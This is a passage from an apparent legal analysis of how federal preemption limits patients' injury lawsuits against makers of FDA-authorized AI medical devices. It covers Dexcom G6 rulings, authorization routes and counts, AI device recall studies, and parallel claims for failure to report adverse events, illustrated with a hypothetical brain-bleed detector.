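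A month after the first *Dickson* ruling, a second court found claims about the G6 preempted. *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc.* (2024), from the federal court in San Diego, concerned the death of a teenage driver, Anthony Higginbottom, in Wyoming in August 2020. His father's complaint alleged that the G6 wrongly read Anthony's glucose as high, that he gave himself extra insulin and his pump delivered more, and that he passed out at the wheel and hit a truck. The judge held that the special controls were specific to the device, and distinguished *Tuttle* because FDA had since published them.

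The dates complicate that distinction. Higginbottom died a year and a half before FDA published the controls. Under the reasoning in *Tuttle*, a judge at that time could not have said whether they were requirements. Dexcom had had to meet FDA's conditions since 2018, so applying them to a 2020 death is not absurd. But the same claim over the same monitor might have survived this defense in 2021 and failed in 2024. For a new type of AI device, it may be years before anyone outside FDA and the maker can easily tell how much protection the maker has.

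The ruling is also less of an endorsement than it first appears. Higginbottom's father did not respond to Dexcom's argument on the second step, so the judge treated the point as conceded and added only a few sentences on the labeling rules. His claims against Tandem, which made the insulin pump, survived the preemption defense. Tandem insisted that the pump was an approved device. The complaint described it as a Class II device that had gone through De Novo and then 510(k), and at that stage the judge had to accept the complaint's version. Tandem never argued that special controls would protect it even so. (The judge dismissed the claims against Tandem anyway, for lack of detail, and allowed the father to try again against both companies.)

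The most recent G6 ruling adds very little. In *Schmidt v. Dexcom*, decided in Michigan on August 2, 2026, a man said that a needle from the G6's applicator had lodged in his arm and had to be surgically removed. Hudson (2026), another defense lawyer, reports that the judge dismissed the case because the complaint did not show that a Michigan court had jurisdiction over Dexcom. The judge added that the dispute would otherwise have gone to arbitration and, failing that, preemption would have ended it. The judge analyzed preemption only briefly because the plaintiff had barely contested it.

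Dexcom has won on this point in three trial courts, all with the same product. Higginbottom's father contested only the first step of the test, and the plaintiff in Michigan hardly contested preemption at all. Defense lawyers would like such rulings to be final. A 2026 post listed in Drug and Device Law's *Express Preemption* says in its title that preemption "Should Have Been The End" of a case about such a device. It opens by objecting that judges seem to give plaintiffs three attempts at a complaint by default.

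### What the Supreme Court might do

Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, make the main academic case against preemption for De Novo devices. They predict that the Supreme Court, which increasingly decides cases on statutory text, would reject it, though they do not call the result certain. Their essay came out five days after the first *Dickson* ruling.

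The clause's text gives patients an argument, because it protects a maker only where there is a federal "requirement applicable" to the device. A De Novo grant classifies a device, and putting a device in Class II does not by itself dictate how the maker must build it. The special controls give the maker some direction, but they apply to a whole type of device, and two companies can meet them with quite different designs. *Riegel*, by contrast, relied partly on the maker's duty to build the one design that FDA had approved.

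Defense lawyers base their case for preemption on FDA's review of De Novo devices. Bexis argued in 2018 that the statute makes "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" the standard for these devices, whereas *Lohr* had denied preemption to a device that FDA had only compared with older ones. Tauber adds that the maker must send FDA its draft label and valid scientific evidence that the special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. These are good reasons not to treat De Novo as a kind of 510(k). They are weaker support for the view that the preemption clause bars every claim, because the clause's effect depends on what FDA requires of the device, and a thorough review can end with only a few requirements.

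*Durnell* makes the academics' prediction seem somewhat less safe, because a majority that paid close attention to the text read a nearly identical clause in the manufacturer's favor. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* takes the decision as further proof that courts may not start from a presumption against express preemption, and attacks a Maryland judge who did so in a device case in May 2026. Without that presumption, a patient with a De Novo device has to win on the clause's wording alone. But *Durnell* also depended on the company's duty to keep using the label the agency had approved. It is not clear that special controls, which specify what a label must cover, create the same duty for the rest of the label.

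A middle position therefore seems more likely than a complete win for either side. The De Novo grant alone would bar no claims, but each special control would bar claims that would add to its requirements. This is only a guess, and no appeals court has yet had to decide the question.

Simon and colleagues also argue that patients *should* be able to sue. They think liability would make companies bear the cost of the risks they create and provide a backup if FDA missed something, without sacrificing innovation. The case for a backup is strongest for De Novo devices, because FDA has the least experience with them. Tauber prefers nationally uniform standards set by FDA to standards set by juries. That concern is fair where FDA has set a standard, but where it hasn't, there is no national rule for a jury to disturb. Simon returned to makers' liability with Sara Gerke in *New case law and liability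 risks for manufacturers of medical AI* (Gerke and Simon, 2025), published in *Science*.

### Which claims each control would displace

The glucose monitor shows how much a De Novo device's protection from injury claims depends on the details of its controls. The table sorts possible claims against Dexcom, assuming that a control displaces only claims about its own subject.

| What FDA requires | Claims it would probably displace | Claims outside its subject |
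|---|---|---|
| Clinical studies that meet set performance requirements | The monitor should have been more accurate than FDA demands, or Dexcom should have run larger studies | A batch of sensors departed from Dexcom's own design |
| A strategy for sending readings securely and reliably, in real time | Dexcom should have sent readings more often or by another method | The alarm was too quiet to wake a sleeping user |
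| A label that gives accuracy in five glucose ranges and the rates of true, false and missed alerts | The label should have described the monitor's accuracy or missed alerts more fully | The label left out a different kind of hazard, such as an allergic reaction to the patch |

On this approach Dickson would probably still have lost her warning claim, because FDA had decided what the label must say about missed alerts. Her design claim would have depended on why the monitor didn't sound an alarm. The performance requirements would have been an obstacle if the reading was wrong, but she might have had a case if the reading was right and the alarm failed for some other reason.

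The judge did not sort her claims like this. He found that FDA had device-specific requirements for the G6, and he treated any further demand about its safety as an addition to them. The clause can be read that way, since it covers any state requirement that is "in addition to" a federal one and relates to safety. But *Lohr* calls for "a careful comparison" of the federal and state requirements. The Congressional Research Service describes the usual method in food and drug cases as case-specific and often granular, with at least some state claims surviving. As long as *Lohr* stands, the narrower approach is better supported. It also explains why the tampon rule on toxic shock did not stop a suit about lead.

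The two approaches differ most over what a maker does after sale. The controls that the court described in *Dickson* concern studies, design and labeling, and none requires Dexcom to keep measuring the accuracy of monitors already in use. FDA could have required this, because the statute lists postmarket surveillance and patient registries among the special controls it may impose. Under the narrower approach, a patient could therefore still argue that Dexcom was careless not to track accuracy. Under the *Dickson* approach, that claim would also fail, even though no special control requires Dexcom to track accuracy. Dexcom would still have to report injuries and malfunctions to FDA, as nearly every maker must, but those reports depend on someone noticing a problem.

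Suppose FDA's special controls for the bleed detector required tests on images from three scanner models and a label naming those models. A claim that the maker should have tested a fourth model would probably fail under either approach. The claim that the label should have told hospitals to retest after changing scanners is harder to call. The maker would argue that FDA had addressed the scanner problem by requiring the label to name the models, and the patient would argue that FDA had never considered what a hospital should do when its scanner changed. The claims over the lack of a built-in alarm and of continued accuracy checks would survive under the narrower approach but fail under *Dickson*.

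If courts followed *Kelsey*, the same would apply to a competitor's device that FDA later cleared as equivalent to the bleed detector. If FDA had added a control requiring the maker to compare the software's flags with radiologists' final readings every month, the patient could not sue the maker for failing to check weekly, but could still sue it for skipping the monthly checks.

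## How FDA has authorized AI devices, and how often they are recalled

FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized, and nearly all of them came through 510(k), the route on which the preemption clause usually doesn't bar injury claims. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). FDA does not publish a breakdown by route, but every submission number starts with K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo request or P for a PMA, so anyone can count the entries for each route. A software vendor did so on September 5 for IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026). The table shows the vendor's count and the legal position for each route.

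| Route | Entries | Share of the list | How likely express preemption is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% | Unlikely while *Lohr* stands, unless a special control addresses the point in dispute |
| De Novo classification | 40 | 2.5% | Unsettled, and probably dependent on how detailed the special controls are |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | 21 | 1.3% | Very likely under *Riegel*, unless the maker broke a federal rule |

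Express preemption gives firm protection to about one entry in 77, so it has taken away very little of patients' right to sue over AI devices as a group. A maker that neglects drift because it expects the preemption clause to protect it has probably misread the law.

The split among authorization pathways has barely changed. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances among 1,247 entries on an earlier version of the list, also 96 percent. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a July 2026 study that found 1,376 clearances among the 1,430 devices authorized through the end of 2025. Of the 86 AI devices FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026, it cleared 84, granted two De Novo and approved none through a PMA, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*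 (2026).

These are counts of authorizations, and one product can have several. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which flags urgent scans, appears five times between July 2024 and May 2025. IntuitionLabs cites a study that found 736 distinct devices behind 1,016 authorizations. The list also leaves out some devices. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, the agency finds entries mainly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms. The list includes whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines as well as small pieces of diagnostic software, and it doesn't show how many patients each product serves. One approved mammography system could matter more in practice than dozens of cleared products that hardly anyone uses. Still, the count would have to be very far off for PMA to be a common route for AI.

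### How one cleared device leads to the next

Products like the hypothetical bleed detector exist, and their history shows how 510(k) works for AI. In February 2018 FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans of possible stroke patients and alerts a specialist. FDA gave this type of device the product code QAS. FDA cleared two detectors of bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage, or ICH) under the same code, HealthICH in 2019 and Viz ICH in 2020, and at least five more between May 2024 and January 2025. None of these bleed detectors needed its own De Novo grant, because ContaCT had already established the device type, even though it was for a different emergency.

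In April 2026 FDA cleared another QAS product, which flags suspected appendicitis on abdominal scans. A device "type" can therefore be broad, since the QAS code now covers products for both clots in the brain and appendicitis. These products may not form a single chain of predicates, because a product code doesn't identify the predicate each maker chose.

For software like this, the maker typically runs the new product on a set of stored scans whose correct readings are known. It reports how many bleeds the software detects and how many false alarms it raises, and FDA compares the results and the intended use with the predicate's. The two products may have been trained on different patients' scans and may work quite differently inside, and the predicate need not use machine learning at all. Each product is compared only with its own predicate, so in principle a slightly weaker product can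 become the predicate for the next one. A test on stored scans measures accuracy only at one point in time and on the scanners that produced those images.

Every product of this type must also meet FDA's special controls in 21 C.F.R. § 892.2080. The label must describe compatible imaging hardware and warn of situations in which the software may fail. If courts followed *Kelsey*, the maker of the bleed detector could cite these controls as a defense to the claim that it should have told hospitals to retest. That defense seems weak if the label also lists the new scanner as compatible, because the label would then have reassured the hospital. Like the glucose monitor's controls, these cover design, testing and labeling but not accuracy after sale.

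After FDA authorizes a new type of device, a second maker can follow quickly. In April 2024, FDA granted the De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two years later, it cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis-flagging product under the same product code. The second maker can file a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request, which also tends to bring a faster decision. Innolitics found that in the second quarter of 2026, the median ordinary 510(k) took 170.5 days from receipt to decision, while the two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days.

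Those two grants created device types that later makers can now use. One was for neuropacs, which sorts MRI patterns to help doctors tell Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders. Its special controls require accuracy and reproducibility tests against a clinical reference standard, a hazard analysis, and technical descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs. The other was for DeepView, which identifies burned tissue that is unlikely to heal by itself. FDA required evidence that it is accurate in different groups of patients and that doctors diagnose better with it than without it. As Innolitics summarizes them, all these requirements concern what the maker must show before sale.

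Makers also use the 510(k) process to change products they already sell. Twelve of the 84 clearances that quarter were "Special" 510(k)s, a shorter form for changes to a maker's own device, with a median wait of 29 days. Lunit changed the model in its mammography software and the software's output. Imeka extended its brain-scan analysis to adolescents. These changes are substantial, and FDA started each review from the version it had already cleared.

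A 510(k) does not require a maker to test its product prospectively, by following new patients as doctors use it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 of those had posted results. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Many makers of the other devices report accuracy on stored data, but for almost all of them nobody has published evidence on whether patients do better.

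Defense lawyers can cite the statement on FDA's page that the devices listed there have met its premarket requirements, including "a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness". That sounds more like *Riegel*'s account of a PMA than *Lohr*'s account of 510(k), and it gives some support to the argument that clearance has changed too much since 1996 for *Lohr* to still fit it. But the statement covers every authorization route and imposes no requirements on any maker.

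### AI devices that FDA approved, and the 2020 reclassification

The few approved devices on the list vary in purpose, and several are old. MelaFind (2011) and Nevisense (2017) help doctors judge whether a spot on the skin could be melanoma. MarginProbe (2012) checks the edges of tissue removed during breast cancer surgery. LUMA (2006) is an imaging system for the cervix. Second Look (2002), QVCAD (2016) and PowerLook Tomo Detection (2017) mark suspicious areas on breast images. In September 2024, FDA approved a Siemens mammography machine, the MAMMOMAT B.brilliant, through a supplement to an older PMA.

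Second Look, QVCAD and PowerLook are computer-aided detection software, which points out places on an image that a doctor may have missed. FDA used to treat such software as Class III. In January 2020 it moved much of this software to Class II: programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms and ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays, and decay on dental X-rays. Makers of these programs then needed a 510(k) instead of a PMA, and had to meet special controls, including tests of whether the software improves the performance of the people reading the images.

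On FDA's list, QVCAD and PowerLook share the product code MYN and have PMA numbers. By 2024 and 2025, FDA was clearing the products with that code through 510(k) instead, including Videa Dental AI and Rayvolve LN, which looks for lung nodules.

The order helped injured patients, though it was about FDA's review and not about lawsuits. If software approved under the old rules misses a tumor, *Riegel* bars a claim that the maker should have designed it better, but *Lohr* usually allows that claim for the same kind of software cleared after 2020. PowerLook moved from approval to clearance even before the order. FDA approved the first version in March 2017, then cleared the second in December 2018 under a different product code. Two women whose tumors the software missed a couple of years apart could therefore have had different rights against the same company.

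The order's effect on products that FDA had already approved is less clear. The decision in *Riegel* rested on the maker's duty to keep building the device as approved, and that duty weakens once the device type no longer needs a PMA. A patient hurt after January 2020 could reasonably argue that the maker's protection from injury claims had weakened too. The maker would answer that FDA had reviewed the safety of that specific product and never withdrew its finding.

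So when FDA lightened its review of this software, state law again applied more broadly to the makers, contrary to the common complaint that federal law has eroded their liability. The same could happen again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) had been under consideration. An exemption would remove the review before sale but not necessarily the special controls, so any preemption would depend on those controls alone.

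### Software that needs no authorization

Some software that doctors rely on never appears on FDA's list because the agency has no authority over it. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Administrative software, electronic patient records and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle are the simple cases. Clinical decision support is a harder case. This software gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.

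Decision support software is exempt from FDA regulation only if it meets conditions in the statute. It must be for professionals rather than patients, let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests a kidney test before a certain prescription, citing the relevant guideline and lab result, could qualify. The bleed detector could not, even if it showed the basis for its findings, because it analyzes CT scans.

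FDA revised its guidance on this boundary in January 2026. In its earlier guidance, FDA expected decision support software to offer the doctor a set of options. Under the new version, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service counts the revision as part of a "somewhat deregulatory approach".

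Patients can sue under ordinary state law both when Congress has excluded the software from the definition of a device and when FDA has merely chosen not to enforce its device rules. In the first case, the preemption clause does not apply because it covers only device requirements. In the second, the software is still a device and the clause applies in theory, but the maker will rarely find a specific federal requirement to set against the patient's claim because FDA has reviewed no design and no label.

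A maker that designs its product to stay outside FDA's authority saves the cost of a submission and gives up almost no preemption of injury claims, because clearance would have provided very little. It also avoids FDA's requirement to report injuries and malfunctions. For excluded software, the prospect of a lawsuit therefore makes up a larger part of the outside pressure on the maker to notice when something goes wrong.

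As of September 2026, FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. In March FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, which helps the company through review but does not allow it to sell the application. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for. If a hospital's doctors consult one and a patient is harmed, its maker has no FDA approval to raise as a defense.

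### What the recall figures show

A recall does not always take a product off the market. The maker may instead correct it where it is in use, which for software often means a patch. The main study of AI recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). In November 2024, the researchers matched 950 AI devices from FDA's list with the agency's recall database.

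Makers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3 percent). Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, about three each, because the study counted every pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate event. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4 percent) took place within a year of the device's clearance.

Makers recalled far less than 43 percent of AI devices, both overall and within a year, so that last figure is not a recall rate for all AI devices. The study estimates that 96.6 percent of devices got through their first year without a recall, which puts the chance of a recall in that year at about 3.4 percent. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives a figure of approximately 43 percent, but for the share of AI devices that lack clinical validation data, not for recalls.

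Lee and colleagues say their figure of 43.4 percent is about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison deserves little weight because FDA had authorized many of these devices only a year or two before the study ended, so there had not been time for later recalls.

The study's estimates of recall-free survival account for that problem and still show a higher rate of first recalls early on. About 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall in year one, compared with roughly 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and less than 1 percent a year over the two after that.

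That pattern suggests the faults were already there when the product went on sale. Drift would more often show up later, after a hospital has replaced a scanner or its mix of patients has changed. But a low rate of late recalls is weak evidence that drift is rare, because a maker recalls a product only after somebody notices a problem.

Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the 182 recall events, and delayed or lost function led to 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with a model's accuracy. FDA's list includes scanners, monitors and laboratory tests that contain some AI, and a maker can recall one of those for a faulty part. The study has no count of the diagnostic errors that came from the AI, let alone from drift.

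The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Public companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recall events and 98.7 percent of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast, and call for more research on this.

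Another possible explanation is that public companies probably sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can find a fault. These companies may also have larger staffs to handle complaints. The analysis adjusted for validation, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for sales. The link between missing validation and recalls is more persuasive, since clinical tests are meant to catch the kind of error that was most common in the recalls. But that link rests on 60 recalled devices and on public summaries, which may leave out studies that makers ran.

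Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the count also misses software updates that makers did not label as recalls. This matters more for AI than for pacemakers, because a company that discovers a drop in accuracy might retrain the model and send out a new version, and the episode would never enter the data.

Adverse event reports should fill some of the gap, but they often lack the detail needed to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI devices in a 2024 study that Lee and colleagues cite. They judged that the AI might have been involved in 108 of the reported problems, and that another 148 reports had too little information to tell. As with the glucose monitors, the total number of reports doesn't show how often devices fail.

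The bleed detector would be missing from both sources. Its maker believed the software was working, so it had no reason to recall it. If the software fails to flag a scan and the scan stays in the ordinary queue, the radiologist who finds the bleed late may never think to report the software.

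## Claims against makers of approved devices that survive preemption

The maker of an approved bleed detector is protected from claims over the design and label that FDA approved, but the patient could still sue it for breaking federal law. *Riegel* allows such a suit, called a parallel claim, because a state that awards damages for breaking FDA's rules adds nothing to what those rules require.

The second limit is that only the federal government may enforce the device law itself, so a patient can sue only over conduct that state law separately prohibits. If a pacemaker has a weaker weld than the one FDA approved, selling it breaks federal law, but the pacemaker would also be defective under state law even if FDA did not exist, so the patient can sue. A company that sends FDA a routine report a month late also breaks federal law, but it doesn't break state law, so a patient can't sue over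 it. Lower courts call the space between the two limits a "narrow gap", a phrase the Congressional Research Service traces to a 2010 appeals court ruling.

### Misleading FDA

The second limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). AcroMed made screws and plates for spinal surgery. In 1984 it asked FDA to clear them for that use through 510(k), and FDA refused. AcroMed tried again in 1985 with help from a consultant, Buckman. FDA refused again and said the device posed risks that other spinal systems did not. The two companies then split the device into parts and asked to sell them for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. FDA agreed in February 1986.

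Surgeons put the screws in spines anyway, which the law allows. About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many patients alleged that the companies had lied to FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

All nine justices ruled against the patients. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for seven of them that a company's relationship with its federal regulator is governed by federal law from beginning to end. FDA can respond to fraud with an injunction, a fine, a seizure or a prosecution, and juries in 50 states would interfere with its choice among them. Fear of lawsuits might also lead companies to send FDA large amounts of information it did not want. The statute requires enforcement to be "by and in the name of the United States". Lora Lohr had sued over carelessness in making her pacemaker lead, a kind of carelessness that state law had long forbidden,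 whereas the fraud claims existed "solely by virtue of" federal disclosure rules.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed only with the result. FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not show that the screws would have been kept off the market without it. Stevens would have allowed a suit if FDA had found fraud and acted to remove the product. He objected that the majority's reasoning left victims without a remedy even in that case.

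*Buckman* involved a 510(k) device, so it also protects the makers of cleared products, which make up most of FDA's AI list. If the maker of a cleared bleed detector had hidden poor test results from FDA, an injured patient could not sue over the deception itself but could still argue, under *Lohr*, that the software was badly designed.

### Selling something other than what FDA approved

Manufacturing claims probably have the best chance of surviving preemption, as even Reed Smith concedes. If the patient received a product that differed from the version FDA approved, that is also a manufacturing defect under state law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let a patient named Bass base his claims against the implant maker Stryker on either a breach of FDA's manufacturing rules or a departure from the processes FDA had approved. The Seventh Circuit,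 in Chicago, reached a similar result in *Bausch v. Stryker*, a 2010 case about a ceramic hip. It found it "counter-intuitive" that Congress would have given makers immunity for breaking federal law.

The federal appeals court that covers Maryland is less favorable to plaintiffs. In 2012 it held, in *Walker v. Medtronic*, that a maker can comply with FDA's requirements even if its device fails to meet its performance specifications.

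The nearest software equivalent to a bad weld is a version that FDA never approved. The maker might have retrained the model, or changed the score at which it flags a scan, without the permission it needed. Drift is different because the hospital is still running the version FDA approved.

### Failing to report known failures

The other main claim is that the maker knew its product was hurting people and did not send FDA the adverse event reports that federal rules require.

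In 2006, Jan Hughes was treated for heavy uterine bleeding with a Boston Scientific device that circulates salt water at 194°F through the uterus. The device leaked and gave her second-degree burns. Her lawyers discovered that the company had written its own criteria for reporting burns, which left out first-degree burns and any second-degree burns that a cream could treat. From 2002 until her injury, the company had filed 62 reports about the device. In 2008, according to a company representative, FDA told it to drop those criteria. The company then filed 495 reports by July 2009, about half of them involving leaks or burns.

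Judge Davis (2011), in *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corporation*, held that neither kind of preemption barred Hughes's claim. He assumed that Mississippi law required reasonable warnings of a product's dangers, and reasoned that a jury could treat the missing reports as a breach of that duty because FDA publishes such reports and doctors use them. *Buckman* did not apply because Hughes was enforcing a state duty and using the federal violation as proof. She also did not need a formal FDA finding that the company had broken the rules.

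Richard Stengel's case reached a higher court. A Medtronic pump that delivered pain medication into his spine left him permanently paraplegic in 2005. According to his complaint, Medtronic had by then learned of risks it did not know about when FDA approved the pump, and had not reported them. FDA inspectors discovered this in 2006 and 2007. Medtronic wrote to doctors in January 2008 and recalled the pump two months later.

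Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously let Stengel's claim proceed. The opinions by Judges Fletcher and Watford (2013), in *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc*, show that a patient has to frame such a case oddly, as a failure to warn FDA rather than doctors. Watford rejected the claim that Medtronic should have warned doctors for the reason Tauber gives in the Dexcom case, that a state can't demand a warning that FDA's rules only allow. Stengel would still have to prove that a report to FDA would have reached his doctors in time. The Supreme Court declined to hear Medtronic's appeal in June 2014, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process* (2014).

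### A duty to doctors is not a duty to FDA

The Ninth Circuit relied on Arizona law in Stengel, but in 2018 the Arizona Supreme Court said the Ninth Circuit had misread that law. Raymond Conklin, the plaintiff in the 2018 case, had a later model of the same pump and alleged that it gave him too much medication and injured him permanently. FDA had already sent Medtronic warning letters about unreported events.

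In *Conklin v. Medtronic*, Justice Pelander (2018) wrote for a unanimous court that a maker can satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who pass the warning on. FDA doesn't treat patients or prescribe devices. It may publish adverse event reports but doesn't have to, and doctors would have to search a database to find the ones it publishes. Reporting to FDA therefore would not satisfy the duty to warn under Arizona law, and failing to report does not breach it. Because only federal law required the reports, *Buckman* barred the claim based on failing to send them.

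Federal appeals courts are split on failure-to-report claims. Bexis counts six with precedents against the claims and three that allow them if state law does. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut, is on both lists. The split is less lopsided than this count. Bexis acknowledges that the survey leaves out some unfavorable decisions, and the six include a court that ruled on reports to the aviation regulator and the Eighth Circuit, whose decision the Ninth Circuit read as not deciding the question.

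*Conklin* seems right that a database entry is a poor substitute for a letter to a surgeon. But that is a reason to doubt that a missing report caused a particular injury, and there was evidence in *Hughes* that doctors and medical journals do rely on the database. Much depends on each state's law on warnings. Connecticut's highest court has recognized a duty to report to FDA, and in 2022 the Second Circuit let such a claim proceed under Connecticut law. Bexis says most states recognize no such claim.

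### Rulings in 2026

Two judges of the federal court in Maryland disagreed within a week about failure-to-report claims. On May 15, in *Merkle v. Medtronic*, one held that Maryland law has no such claim and that *Buckman* would bar it anyway. The other judge decided *DiToto v. Nevro Corporation* (2026) six days later. Perry DiToto had a stimulator in his back to treat pain. He alleged that it gave him two violent shocks while he was adjusting it with a company representative's instructions over the phone, and that he later needed a wheelchair for all but the shortest distances. He also alleged that Nevro had misreported more than 1,900 adverse events between 2015 and 2020.

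The judge let nearly all of DiToto's claims proceed, including those over manufacturing, reporting and the training of sales staff. DiToto could also sue over promises the sales staff had made to him, because federal law already requires a company's voluntary promises to be truthful. Reed Smith finds that last ruling plausible but criticizes the rest. Some of the criticism is fair, because the judge did not discuss *Walker*'s holding on manufacturing claims and allowed the training claim without naming any federal training requirement that Nevro broke.

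In *Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, decided in New York on March 31, the maker mostly won. A child's cochlear implant failed after fluid allegedly leaked into it, and scarring limited what a replacement could do. The judge dismissed the claims over design, manufacture, warnings and fraud, largely as preempted. Three negligence claims survived, but only because the company had not raised preemption against them, according to Reed Smith. The judge also thought New York law might sometimes require a maker to report to FDA as a step toward alerting doctors. That did not help this family, who had alleged in their complaint that FDA had received "multitudes" of reports about the implant.

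The case most like drift is the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Luckey v. Abbott Laboratories, Inc* (2026), about a heart valve that wore out too soon. Abbott had allegedly marketed the valve as lasting at least 15 years. Yeary, who writes for the same defense blog as Bexis, reports that FDA approved it in 2016 and Ronald Luckey received one in 2018. By 2023, published research suggested that some of these valves were deteriorating within five years. Abbott wrote to doctors and patients and withdrew the product. When surgeons removed Luckey's valve in 2024, it showed signs of early deterioration. Judge Danny Reeves dismissed every claim on March 26 because, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abbott Labs Eludes Kentucky State-Law Claims in Heart Valve Suit* (2026), Luckey had not shown that any of them fit the "narrow exception" to preemption. Evidence that an approved product declines faster than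 expected does not by itself show that its maker broke a federal rule.

Makers usually win these cases. Reed Smith's *Hardly a Shock PMA Preemption Prevails in New Mexico* (2026) counts 729 opinions on preemption for approved devices and reports that the "vast majority" found preemption. In one of them, from February, the court dismissed an entire case over a spinal stimulator made by Nevro, the company DiToto sued. Reed Smith defends device makers and calls the list a "scorecard", though it includes losses such as *DiToto*. The tally counts opinions rather than patients, so it leaves out cases that settled before a ruling and people who never sued. Even with these gaps, there is little doubt that makers usually win.

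### Naming the violation without seeing the file

Many of these cases end before the patient sees any company documents. A federal complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and plaintiffs usually can't demand the maker's records until they get past that stage. For a parallel claim, those facts must include a violation of federal law, but the specification that FDA approved is in a confidential PMA file.

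In *Wieder*, the parents alleged that workers applied a silicone sealant by hand without proper quality control. The judge required them to identify a specific departure from FDA's requirements. General references to good manufacturing practice, a voluntary recall and a high failure rate were not enough, and the secrecy of the file did not excuse the parents from this requirement. They eventually named a particular rule, but the judge held that they had raised it too late. Reed Smith goes further and argues that FDA must have approved the hand-applied sealant when it reviewed the manufacturing process. That argument assumes the workers were following the process described in the file, which the parents had no way to check.

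The judge in *DiToto* was much more lenient and accepted the stimulator's failure as evidence that Nevro had built it wrongly. Reed Smith replies that a malfunction does not prove a violation, which is correct, since FDA approves devices knowing that some will fail. But if courts use that principle to decide who gets discovery, most patients will depend on someone else having already caught the maker. Hughes's lawyers obtained the company's own reporting criteria through discovery, and Stengel had the results of an FDA inspection.

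A patient suing over a model would need to know about its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the data that produced them, and the scores a version had to reach before the maker released it. Makers normally publish none of these. The patient's one missed scan proves very little, because if FDA approved a detector that catches 95 percent of bleeds, it expected the detector to miss one in 20.

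Suppose the hospital reviewed 100 confirmed bleeds and found that the software had missed 15 instead of the expected five. That would be good evidence that something had gone wrong, but it would not show whether the maker had shipped the wrong version or the right version had made more errors on the new scanner's images. Only shipping the wrong version would support a manufacturing claim. An expert could find out which had happened more easily than for most implants, by comparing the hospital's copy with the approved version bit for bit. But the maker holds the approved version, and the patient would first have to persuade a judge to order the maker to hand it over.

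### What the maker knew and what it never checked

On the facts given so far, the patient with an approved bleed detector has no parallel claim, because the software is the version FDA approved and the maker knows of no missed bleeds.

Now suppose that two other hospitals had told the maker about patients who were badly hurt when the software missed bleeds after a scanner change, and the maker had told nobody. The patient could bring a claim like Hughes's, which might survive in Connecticut but would fail in Arizona. Where it survived, the patient would still have to show that a report to FDA would have changed what the hospital did. Hughes argued that her doctor would have chosen a different treatment. This hospital had chosen its software two years earlier, so somebody there would have had to find the report in FDA's database and connect it with the new scanner. The patient could not rely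 on the argument that FDA would have stepped in, because Davis rejected that theory as speculation.

Without those two complaints there would be no claim, even if a simple check would have revealed the problem. The claim the Ninth Circuit upheld in Stengel was about risks Medtronic already knew of, although Stengel's complaint also alleged a duty "to monitor the product" and "to discover and report" problems. Watford described the duty to report as starting when a company learns of an incident. DiToto alleged a failure to investigate adverse events as well as to report them, but the judge discussed only the reporting. Neither court held that a maker must look for failures nobody has brought to its attention.

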